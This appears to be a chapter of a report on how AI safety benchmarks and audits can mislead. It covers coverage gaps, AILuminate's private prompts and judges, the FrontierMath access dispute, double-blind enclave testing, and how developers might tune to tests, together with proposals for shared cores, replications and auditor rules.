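A safety benchmark can also mislead by leaving out important dangers, even if developers haven't tuned the model to the benchmark and the model doesn't recognize the test. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks intended to help prevent or reduce harm from AI. They classified each benchmark by hand according to the risks it covers, how it measures them, and how it connects its measurements to the real world. They sorted the risks by whether researchers are aware of them and whether researchers understand how the failures occur.

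| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised and understood | 170 | Fixed attack prompts, bias templates |
| Recognised but not yet understood | 33 | Automated searches for new attacks |
| Documented in other research but neglected in safety testing | 5 | Failures on unfamiliar kinds of data, greater harm to vulnerable groups |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Herding among several interacting models |

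The review identifies weaknesses in tool use and failures in multi-step reasoning as largely unexplored. It also found that 186 of the benchmarks (89%) use fixed data, the easiest kind to tune to, and that 143 (68%) test only single exchanges, so they miss dangers that build up over a conversation. Developers who tune to such tests can raise their scores without reducing those dangers.

Adding more benchmarks may not fill the gap. An evaluator who picked three of the 210 benchmarks at random would have a 31% chance of getting only single-exchange tests and a 53% chance of getting only tests of recognised, well-understood risks.

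Like the counts from launch announcements, these figures leave out how many evaluators use each benchmark, so they don't show how large the blind spot is in practice. The count for unforeseen risks is low partly by definition, since a fixed benchmark can hardly target a danger nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues treat their counts as signs of trends, not precise measurements.

Most benchmarks also leave out how often a failure would occur in real use and how much harm it would do. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make it. On AIR-BENCH 2024, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful or toxic requests and 15.2% of sexual ones, about three times the rate. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations,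 hateful or toxic requests make up 0.14% of all requests and sexual ones 5.93%. By the proposed formula, failures on hateful or toxic requests would occur in about 0.007% of all requests and failures on sexual ones in about 0.9%, or about 130 times as often. The paper gives the second figure as 0.12%, which does not follow from the formula.

This estimate assumes that real requests are as likely to succeed as the benchmark's prompts, and it ignores severity, so a rare request for help with a weapon would count for little. It still shows how an unweighted score can misdirect tuning. A developer gets the same credit for preventing ten failures whether users make such requests daily or almost never, and whether the harm would be trivial or catastrophic.

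## Hidden test sets and who holds them

Developers can't tune a model to test items they have never seen. But when the items are secret, everyone else has to trust whoever holds them to write good ones, mark the answers correctly and treat all developers alike. MLCommons, for example, describes the procedure for its AILuminate benchmark in detail but keeps the official prompts and judge models private.

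### How AILuminate turns new prompts into a published grade

MLCommons paid for new prompts instead of collecting existing ones. It considered more than 25 potential suppliers, invited six to make full proposals and hired three, each of which wrote about a third of the prompts. According to a questionnaire appended to Ghosh and colleagues' paper, contracts barred the suppliers from licensing the same prompts to anyone else. New prompts start out uncontaminated because no model has trained on them. Using several suppliers makes it harder to tune a model to one group of writers' habits.

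Suppliers provided surplus prompts, so MLCommons could fill both the practice and the official test and keep a reserve to replace official prompts that leak. Separating the two tests keeps developers from training on the prompts that decide the grade. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official prompts per language. The prompts and judge models make up four versions of the test.

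| Version | Prompts | Judge models | Publishable under MLCommons' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, openly licensed | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, on request | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, on request | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

To prevent another kind of gaming, MLCommons doesn't disclose exactly which judge models it uses or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who had the judges could build them into its product as a filter and block every answer they would flag. The product would then earn a perfect score while still giving any harmful answers that the judges overlook. MLCommons does explain that it trained the judges on sample answers, using the majority label from three human raters for each one.

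Below the top grade, with its fixed limit of 0.1%, grades depend on the ratio

S* = S_model / S_ref,

where S_model is the model's rate of harmful answers and S_ref is the rate for a reference system. For the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two rates. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns Very Good, below 1.5 Good, below 3 Fair, and 3 or more Poor.

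Ghosh and colleagues expect this ratio to offset much of the judges' error, because the same judges grade the reference system. But if the judges wrongly flag about the same number of safe answers from every system, the ratio moves towards 1. Suppose 0.5% of a model's answers are unsafe, compared with 1% of the reference system's, giving a true ratio of 0.5. If false alarms add one percentage point to each rate, the ratio becomes 0.75 and the model drops from Very Good to Good.

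Coarse grades also limit what a developer can learn from an official run. One overall grade and 12 hazard grades contain at most about 30 bits of information (one bit answers one yes-or-no question), while separate verdicts on all the prompts could contain up to 12,000.

Developers may publish only official results under MLCommons' name. They can still try many variants on the practice test and submit the best, but luck on the practice prompts won't carry over to the official ones. They must also state the benchmark version. The product they advertise must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested, so that a developer can't earn a grade with an unusually cautious model and then use that grade to sell a different one.

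### What developers can still learn

When only the developer can run a model, an evaluator normally has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, so one official run could give the developer a copy of all 12,000 prompts. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college admissions test. Students also see the questions but remember few of them, whereas a server can log every word.

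Developers may agree not to keep logs, but even an honest company can make a mistake. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of letting the prompts slip into training data, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. That developer's next model would have an advantage on a test that readers believe is uncontaminated.

Large numbers of requests for harmful material would normally trigger a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons sends its prompts through channels that providers have approved in advance. Providers may also be able to use these channels to identify which requests belong to a test. A provider could then filter test requests more strictly than requests from customers, although MLCommons describes no such case.

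Repeated scoring leaks information as well. The official test's coarse grades make this slow, but the online practice test uses the same private judges. A developer could change one behavior of its model, such as how it words refusals, and see whether the practice score moves, learning what the judges score highly without access to them. The questionnaire lists a tight limit on evaluations per developer as a safeguard that AILuminate had not adopted.

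### Errors and gaps that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because its tasks were public, but outsiders can't do the same for AILuminate's official prompts. MLCommons had 15 volunteers each check 30 to 50 prompts for realism, across four languages. Together they checked at most 750 prompts, equal to about 3% of the 24,000 prompts for a single language.

Outsiders have difficulty establishing even basic facts about the prompts. MLCommons now calls them human-authored, but it had asked suppliers to record whether a language model generated or translated any part of each prompt. Its accounts of the demo set also conflict. *Technical Users* describes it as a sample of the official test, while MLCommons' release announcement and the technical paper describe it as part of the practice test. If *Technical Users* were right, a tenth of the official prompts would be public.

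Gaps in coverage are harder to find than faulty prompts. The public hazard list shows that the first version doesn't test for bias, but it doesn't show which topics are missing within a hazard. The demo set has about 100 prompts per hazard. If 10 of the 1,000 practice prompts for a hazard dealt with one danger, a random demo sample would include none of them about 35% of the time, so a reader who found none couldn't tell whether the full practice set left that danger out. If it did, the official prompts probably would too, since the same suppliers wrote them to the same specification.

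### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Whoever holds a hidden test set may have a reason to favour one of the companies whose models it evaluates. Truong and colleagues warn that an organisation that runs a benchmark and also sells services to developers might shape the test to suit its clients. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns FrontierMath.

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 and kept most of the problems private. OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Some mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role.

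Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He acknowledged that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI later said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

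Comparing a model's scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 could reveal training on the solutions, but only if the effect were large. For a model that solves 25% of both sets, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, so even if the sets were equally hard, a gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's own test used a different set of problems and might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

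OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems and had access to them, while its competitors did not. This was unfair to those competitors whether or not OpenAI misused its access. If the benchmark had been public, every developer could have studied it. Keeping the problems private did not prevent mistakes either, since Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems about 19 months after the launch.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

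Until recently, testing a secret model with secret prompts meant that either the developer or the evaluator had to risk sharing theirs. On 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a method that lets both keep their material secret. Two evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either.

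One evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI. It used AILuminate's reserve prompts, which no model had ever processed, and its own staff graded the answers. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which brought prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

Both tests ran in an enclave, a protected computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties who don't trust each other can use one. When the enclave starts, its chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it's running. The signature relies on secrets the manufacturer built into the chip, so nobody else should be able to forge it. Each party compares this fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to, and sends its model or prompts only if the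 two fingerprints match.

Both parties must also approve the code before it runs. If one party wants to hide part of its code, a program checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave then runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The pilot did not fully meet this design. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it so that others could check it would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report that contained the fingerprint. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer, so the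 evaluators still had to trust the company they were testing, although much less than if they had sent it the prompts in plain text.

Even a perfect enclave would show only that the agreed software ran and that nobody saw anything they weren't allowed to see. It can't show that the prompts cover the right dangers or that AVERI's staff graded the answers correctly. The evaluator also can't tell from the fingerprint alone whether customers use the same model with the same filters. Trask and colleagues report no scores, and the paper's co-authors come from all the organisations in the pilot, so it is a demonstration by the participants, not an outside audit.

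This secrecy also has a drawback for safety. Hiding which prompts produced harmful answers prevents Google from tuning the model to them, but also from fixing those specific failures or objecting that a prompt was faulty. An evaluator could release the failed prompts afterwards and replace them with new ones.

### Rotating prompts, and who scored AILuminate's longevity

In 2026, MLCommons began to build a system that replaces AILuminate's prompts when measurements suggest they have become less useful, instead of on a fixed schedule. It draws on item response theory, which exam boards use to choose questions. In a common version, the probability that a model handles prompt *i* safely is

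P = 1/(1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))),

where θ is the model's overall level of safety, bᵢ is the difficulty of the prompt, and aᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The information that the prompt provides about θ is aᵢ²P(1 − P). A prompt that a model handles safely 99% of the time therefore provides about 25 times less information than one it handles safely half the time.

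Replacing uninformative prompts makes a benchmark better at ranking models but can distort a pass mark. Suppose a model never fails on 900 easy prompts and fails 10% of the time on 100 hard ones, for an overall failure rate of 1%. If MLCommons replaced 450 of the easy prompts with hard ones, the rate would rise to 5.5% even though the model hadn't changed. Comparing the model with a reference system would help, but the fixed limit for the top grade would become harder to meet. MLCommons plans to rebalance coverage and difficulty after each change, which should limit this problem.

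MLCommons also plans to accept prompts from its staff, volunteers at member organisations, members of the public and hired specialists. A wider range of writers could fill gaps that three suppliers left. But more people would know parts of the hidden test, and some of the volunteers may work for companies whose models are tested. MLCommons intends to record who wrote each prompt and why it was included, so an auditor could at least look for conflicts of interest.

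MLCommons cites BenchRisk as evidence that benchmarks age badly. The framework scores benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 ways of failing. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applied it to 26 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (reduces none of the known risks) to 100 (reduces all of them). The median score for longevity was 5, while AILuminate scored 75 and also had the highest composite score.

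MLCommons calls BenchRisk "independent", but several people worked on both BenchRisk and AILuminate, including Sean McGregor, BenchRisk's lead author, and Heather Frase. The AILuminate paper's questionnaire is an early version of a tool for assessing benchmarks in general, and its list of failures closely resembles BenchRisk's approach. AILuminate's high BenchRisk score is therefore not an outside assessment, although people who knew those risks while designing AILuminate may have built a better benchmark.

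The longevity score also measures precautions, not how long a benchmark stays useful. Secrecy counts as a precaution, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* concludes that every low-scoring benchmark would gain substantially from more of it. AILuminate's score of 75 is therefore partly a result of counting secrecy, so it can't show whether secrecy works. Akhtar and colleagues could not establish that either, with only four private benchmarks.

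### Private questions and public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules, while the design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT already works this way. Its owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

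Their case for private content draws on strategic classification, a branch of theory about people who change their behaviour to suit a known scoring rule. The evaluator first chooses a rule *f*. A developer whose model is currently *x* then picks a changed version x′ that maximises

E[f(x′)] − c(x, x′),

the expected reward minus the cost of the change. Suppose a better score is worth 5 units. A narrow fix for certain test items costs 1, and a general improvement that would raise the score on any items costs 3. If the items are public, the narrow fix yields a profit of 4 and the general improvement only 2. If the items are hidden and the developer thinks the fix has a 30% chance of matching them, its expected profit falls to 0.5, so the general improvement becomes the better choice. The developer would switch once that chance fell below 60%.

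Other results in this theory support openness. Truong and colleagues cite work showing that a hidden rule can become less accurate when the evaluator misjudges what people believe about it. For example, a developer who wrongly guessed that a safety test penalised any mention of medicine might train its model to refuse harmless health questions. Publishing the marking standard, as MLCommons does, reduces this danger. Developers may also work out a fixed hidden rule by comparing their results, which gives those with more contacts an advantage.

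The proposal is less clear about scoring. Truong and colleagues include scoring rules in the content to hide, but their conclusion calls for public scoring methods. AILuminate falls between the two, publishing its grade limits but keeping secret how it combines the judges' verdicts. Outsiders can therefore check how a failure rate becomes a grade, but they can't verify the failure rate itself.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

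The US Federal Reserve has faced a similar choice with its annual stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and help determine how much capital they must hold. For years it described its models only in general terms. One concern was that banks, if they knew the details, would move into assets whose risks the models underestimated. In a 2013 speech, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, also warned that if banks adopted the Fed's models in place of their own, the result could be a "model monoculture" vulnerable to a single common failure.

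In 2019, the Fed agreed to publish more about its bank stress tests, including estimated losses on hypothetical loans, much as MLCommons releases practice prompts. In October 2025, it proposed to publish the full models and invite public comment on them and on the recession scenarios. It said this would make the tests more transparent and accountable, since outsiders could challenge mistakes that affect how much capital banks must hold.

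Bernanke's warning also counts against making the design of AI tests public. Even if the questions stay secret, developers could copy the published hazard list and marking standard instead of writing their own, and so miss whatever those leave out. MLCommons already encourages companies to build AILuminate into their in-house testing. This adds a useful check if companies keep their other tests, but creates the monoculture Bernanke described if they drop them.

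## Which parts of evaluation to share and which to vary

Evaluators can share some parts of an evaluation and vary others. For example, they can record different tests in the same log format, or run the same tests and score the results with different judge models. Whether to share a part depends on how much effort sharing saves, whether anyone would notice a fault in that part, and how much effort a second version would take.

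### Six layers compared

| Layer | What sharing gains | How sharing fails | What would limit the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log format | Others can search and rescore old runs | Every log omits the same information | Outsiders regularly try to reproduce results from the logs |
| Harness | Less duplicated work, fairer comparisons | One bug distorts every test | A sample of reruns on separately written software |
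| Test items | Direct comparison of models | Leaks, tuning and gaps affect every user | A small common core, with each evaluator adding its own tests |
| Judge models | The same marking for every model | Every evaluator accepts the same wrong verdicts | Judges from several model families, checked against human labels |
| Vendors | Pooled experience, one repair for all customers | One faulty environment spoils several developers' results | A second vendor for part of the work |
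| Hazard lists | An agreed minimum of coverage | Nobody tests for a danger missing from the list | Separately written lists, and money for unlisted dangers |

Log formats are the safest layer to share because they have little effect on what evaluators look for. If a format has no field for memory limits, someone will notice when a result is hard to reproduce, and can add the field.

Hazard lists are the riskiest part of an evaluation to share, because no test will reveal what they omit. A second list also takes fairly few resources to produce, mainly experts' time. Evaluators can still pool their lists if they write them separately first. The merged list then includes every danger that any of them thought of.

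A second harness or vendor costs much more, which is partly why Apollo Research gave up its own framework. But faults in a harness or a vendor's setup often leave traces, as the open connection at Irregular did in its transcripts. Evaluators can therefore share a harness and vendor for most work and pay for an alternative on a sample. Judge models are much easier to vary, because evaluators who use Inspect can change the judge with a small edit.

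The hardest choice is whether to share or vary test items. Evaluators need some shared items to compare models, and one larger test can be better than three small ones if the small ones would miss many of the same dangers. But developers also tend to tune their models to shared items.

### What the international network standardises

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes closest to an official position on these choices. The network connects government bodies, including AISI and CAISI, from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic marking.

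Evaluators should mark every model in a comparison with the same criteria and graders. They can still use a variety of graders, since a panel of three judges treats models equally if all three mark every answer. Whether to keep prompts and settings the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Evaluators should keep a prompt fixed if they want to know how well it works on different models, but adapt it to each model if they want to know the most that model can do.

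The network also recommends established software, such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, because evaluators who write their own code are likely to introduce errors. It notes that more varied test items reduce the risk from quirks the items share, but does not warn that shared software carries a similar risk. Evaluators should keep full logs, including the judge's, and record the model version, the host and the exact version of the code. They can still choose the benchmark, judge and number of items, as long as they document and justify their choices.

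Evaluators who adjust prompts to improve a model's score should do so on different items from those they use for the final result. The network suggests starting with 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but says the number of items matters more than the percentage. On a small benchmark, splitting the items makes the final score much less precise. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would leave 40 to 59 for the final test, and a score of 75% would have a standard error of about 6 or 7 points, instead of 3 with the full set.

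This advice comes without measurements of how much each practice helps. It also doesn't cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards or models' propensity to misbehave, which include many of the tests in earlier sections. The network's members have tested agents jointly. The UK, Singapore and Japan led one such exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Its aim was to develop better, shared ways of testing agents across these areas, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The members were therefore looking for methods they could share while the content varied.

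After a meeting in San Diego, the UK AI Security Institute reported growing agreement on core principles but no established way to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. A mandatory common method for agents would therefore be premature.

### Common formats and a small common core

Common log and task formats let one evaluator run another's tests without rewriting them. The best evidence that this saves work is Kapoor and colleagues' estimate of how much installation time a common harness saves. The main danger is that publishing a full log would expose a hidden test, because the log contains the test items. Evaluators could exchange full logs privately and publish only the settings and the verdict on each item.

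Evaluators could also agree on a few common tests and spend the rest of their budgets on tests they choose themselves. Suppose there are 40 hazards, and each of five evaluators can afford to test for ten.

| Arrangement | Hazards that at least one evaluator tests | Hazards that all five test |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same ten | 10 | 10 |
| Core of four, six others at random | 25.5 on average | About 4 |
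| No core, ten at random | 30.5 on average | Almost none |
| Core of four, the rest divided up | 34 | 4 |

The core reduces coverage by about five hazards when evaluators choose their other hazards at random. They can more than make up for this by agreeing to divide up the remaining hazards. Without such an agreement, most of them would probably choose the best-known hazards, and coverage would be lower than the table shows.

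The shared core needs many items even if it covers few hazards. With 1,000 prompts per model, the difference between harmful-answer rates of 1% and 2% is only about 1.8 standard errors. Developers will also tune their models to the core. Evaluators can look for this by also testing the core hazards with their own items and checking whether newer models do unusually well on the shared ones.

The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Baack and colleagues found that launch announcements share too few tests for easy comparison, which supports having a shared core. The probability theory supports varying the rest. Neither shows whether evaluators would spend their free budgets on neglected dangers.

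### Checking the harness and the judge

To check a shared harness, an evaluator can rerun a random sample of tasks on a second harness written by other people. At the average price Kapoor and colleagues paid, 200 agent runs would cost about $370. Getting the benchmark to work on the second harness would take additional labour. The evaluator should also repeat the sample on the first harness, because agents don't always get the same result twice.

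If chance alone changes the result on 10% of tasks, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 200 runs is

√(0.10/200) ≈ 2.2 points.

This would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the 6-point difference Anthropic found between memory limits, but not a 2-point effect. Anthropic's finding is also the best evidence for the method, since Anthropic investigated only because its scores differed from those on another system. Reruns can't detect faults that both systems share. For example, CAISI's version of Cybench would be a poor check on the copy in Inspect Evals, because it is derived from that copy.

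For judge models, the network recommends checking a representative sample of verdicts against human judgements. It also suggests *prediction-powered inference*, which uses such a sample to correct the judge's average:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose a judge flags 3% of 12,000 answers as harmful. People then check a random 500 and find that 20, or 4%, are harmful. The judge flagged 12 of those 20 and two harmless answers, or 2.8% of the sample. Adding the 1.2-point difference to the judge's original 3% gives a corrected rate of 4.2%. Its standard error is about 0.65 points, compared with 0.88 for an estimate from the human labels alone. At $20 per label, the sample costs $10,000, compared with $240,000 for checking every answer.

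The correction works even if every available judge makes the same mistakes, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right. A judge from a second model family helps find individual errors, because people can check the answers on which the two judges disagree. Adding those answers to the random sample would bias the correction. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even a judge from another developer may add little variety.

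### Fresh replications on a schedule

Fresh replications have the best track record of these designs. Researchers have used them to test the scores on both ImageNet and GSM8K. If evaluators committed to replicating benchmarks on a schedule, they would also test ones that nobody had doubted, and developers would gain less by tuning to items that would soon be out of date.

The main burden is writing new items. GSM1k's builders kept only 57% of the problems they collected. At that rate, replacing a quarter of a 1,000-item benchmark each year would take about 440 drafts to yield 250 new items. Evaluators could use the 750 remaining items to help check whether the new ones were harder, although models may have had time to overfit to the older items. Wohnig and colleagues propose publishing retired items so that outsiders can find errors without spoiling a live test.

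### Why random tasks reduce targeted tuning

New test items won't help if they cover the same narrow range of tasks. A developer can train for that range and neglect everything else, even if it never sees an item in advance. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this problem as a game between one evaluator and one developer.

Let f(θ) be the performance of model θ on task *f*, and let μ(f) be the task's importance to society. The evaluator wants the developer to build the model with the highest value of

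Σ μ(f) f(θ).

Truong and colleagues analyze a setting in which an evaluator and a developer each know only some of the tasks that matter. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then builds a model to maximize the model's expected score. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set can guarantee the best outcome for society if the evaluator is unaware of some tasks.

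Now suppose that the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden pool. The developer will train for every task it thinks the pool might contain. Some of these tasks may test for dangers that the developer knows about but the evaluator has never considered. Keeping the pool secret can therefore encourage work on dangers that the evaluator has no test for.

How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. If π(f) is the probability that the developer gives to drawing task *f*, society's loss compared with the best possible model is at most

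4B · TV(μ, π).

*B* is the largest difference in performance between any two models on any task, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches 0.25.

The developer also has to overestimate what the evaluator knows. If the evaluator publishes its hazard list, as MLCommons does, the developer can see which hazards the pool is unlikely to cover and has less reason to work on them.

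### Repeated rounds and new tasks

A single random task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator would normally draw several. With *k* tasks per round, the variance of the score is roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks. But the developer sees the tasks after each round and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. If |F| is the total number of tasks that matter, the bound on society's loss after *t* rounds is

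4B · kt/(kt + |F|).

With 400 tasks in total, the fraction kt/(kt + |F|) is 9% after ten rounds of four tasks and 44% after ten rounds of 32. But the larger draws reduce the standard error of each score from about σ/2 to σ/6.

The evaluator can slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but the developer will eventually learn which kinds never appear. To prevent this, the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task it has neglected. In the model, the evaluator finds a gap in each round and moves a share ρ of its sampling towards that gap. If ρ is 0.1, only 12% of the original mix remains after 20 rounds. As the mix approaches what matters to society, a developer that learns the mix will train for the right things.

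Truong and colleagues also derive a rule for the best number of tasks per round:

k* = σρ|F|/(√(ρ|F|) − σ).

For 400 tasks, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, this gives a draw of about two tasks. The standard error would then be about 21 points, too large for most comparisons. The rule adds the score's variance to society's loss and weights them equally. An evaluator who cares more about precision would draw more tasks.

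To illustrate the theory, Truong and colleagues ran a semi-synthetic experiment, with tasks from real data and simulated developers. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to estimate which of eight underlying skills each question required. The simulated game used 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only four of the skills and 90 of the tasks. The developer had a fixed total of skill to distribute, so improving one skill meant giving up some of another.

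However many tasks the evaluator published, the developer concentrated on the four skills that the evaluator knew about. Under random selection, a developer that knew about most of the skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best outcome for society. In a simulation of 200 rounds, society's loss kept growing if the evaluator added no new kinds of task, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator did add new kinds, the loss rose at first and then fell. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

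The experiment shows that the theory is internally consistent, but it is not evidence about how companies behave. Total skill is fixed in the model, so narrow and broad training must conflict, whereas a real developer might improve everything at once by using more computing power. Finding the gaps may also be harder than in the model. User complaints can reveal common failures, but a rare catastrophic failure may produce none until it happens. Even known gaps take work to fill. HELM, a long-running collection of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year.

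### What the new laws fix

None of four recent sets of rules requires developers or auditors to use a particular test. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An earlier draft would have pushed harder towards uniformity. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which a state commission would have written the standards for assessing AI systems.

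California's AB 1405 regulates the people who sell audits. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register, independence rules and a ban, from 2029, on unregistered auditors. Illinois' SB 315 goes further and requires audits of the largest developers. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The network cites an appendix to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

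| Rule | Does it fix the test? | Does it fix the auditor? | Does it impose a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No, applicants propose their methods | Sets criteria for official designation | No developer has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | The digest mentions no test | Requires registration and independence | Applies to anyone who sells covered audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, it refers to accepted standards | Requires competence and independence | Large developers need a yearly audit from 2028 |
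| EU code, Appendix 3 | Sets qualities that any test must have | Not the subject of this requirement | Applies to developers that sign the code |

These rules allow several methods, but some provisions could still lead auditors to use similar ones. SB 813 requires the state agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits that developers have commissioned under similar rules. That saves money, but several regulators could rely on the same auditor's report and miss the same danger. An audit under a standard the agency has identified will also count as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, which gives developers a reason to prefer such audits.

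In Illinois, the phrase "generally accepted" could have a similar effect. Accountants have established standards, but California is still setting up working groups to identify standards for AI. The first few firms to audit large developers may therefore set the norm for everyone else.

Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the section on those frameworks. Two equally strict auditors could therefore apply different safety limits because their clients had written different frameworks, and a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

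### One standard or several auditors

Wohnig and colleagues argue for a single system modelled on supervised exams, in which every model would answer secret questions in the same sealed environment and small laboratories would take part on the same terms as large ones. Readers could compare results directly, and developers couldn't choose whichever test made their models look best. They have built a prototype, PeerBench, so they have an interest in the idea. They intend it to supplement open benchmarks, with many people writing and reviewing the questions. Their design therefore shares the harness and the rules but varies the question writers, though a fault in the shared environment could still affect every result.

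One auditor can catch what another misses, but whether using several helps depends on who chooses them. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 10% chance of passing a dangerous model.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| One auditor that the regulator picks | 10% |
| Any one of the five, after the developer tries them all | 41% |
| Two auditors that the regulator picks, both of which must approve | 1% |

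If developers can try one auditor after another until one approves, having more auditors makes approval easier. Auditors also compete for clients, which gives them a reason to be more lenient. The same five auditors offer much better protection when the developer can't choose among them and needs more than one approval. Requiring more approvals also causes more false alarms. If each auditor passes 95% of safe models, requiring two approvals would hold back almost 10% of them. The 1% figure is optimistic too. If the auditors share half of their misses, about 5% of dangerous models would still get through.

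The engrossed bill for Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, has the developer choose and pay its auditor each year. It bars financial interests between the two parties and payments that depend on the audit's result. But a developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year, and the auditor would know this.

A regulator could reduce auditor shopping by assigning auditors to developers, or by making developers disclose every audit they begin, including those they abandon. The Illinois bill requires developers to publish a redacted audit report that describes the auditor's methods, so outsiders could at least see whether developers were moving to auditors that check less.
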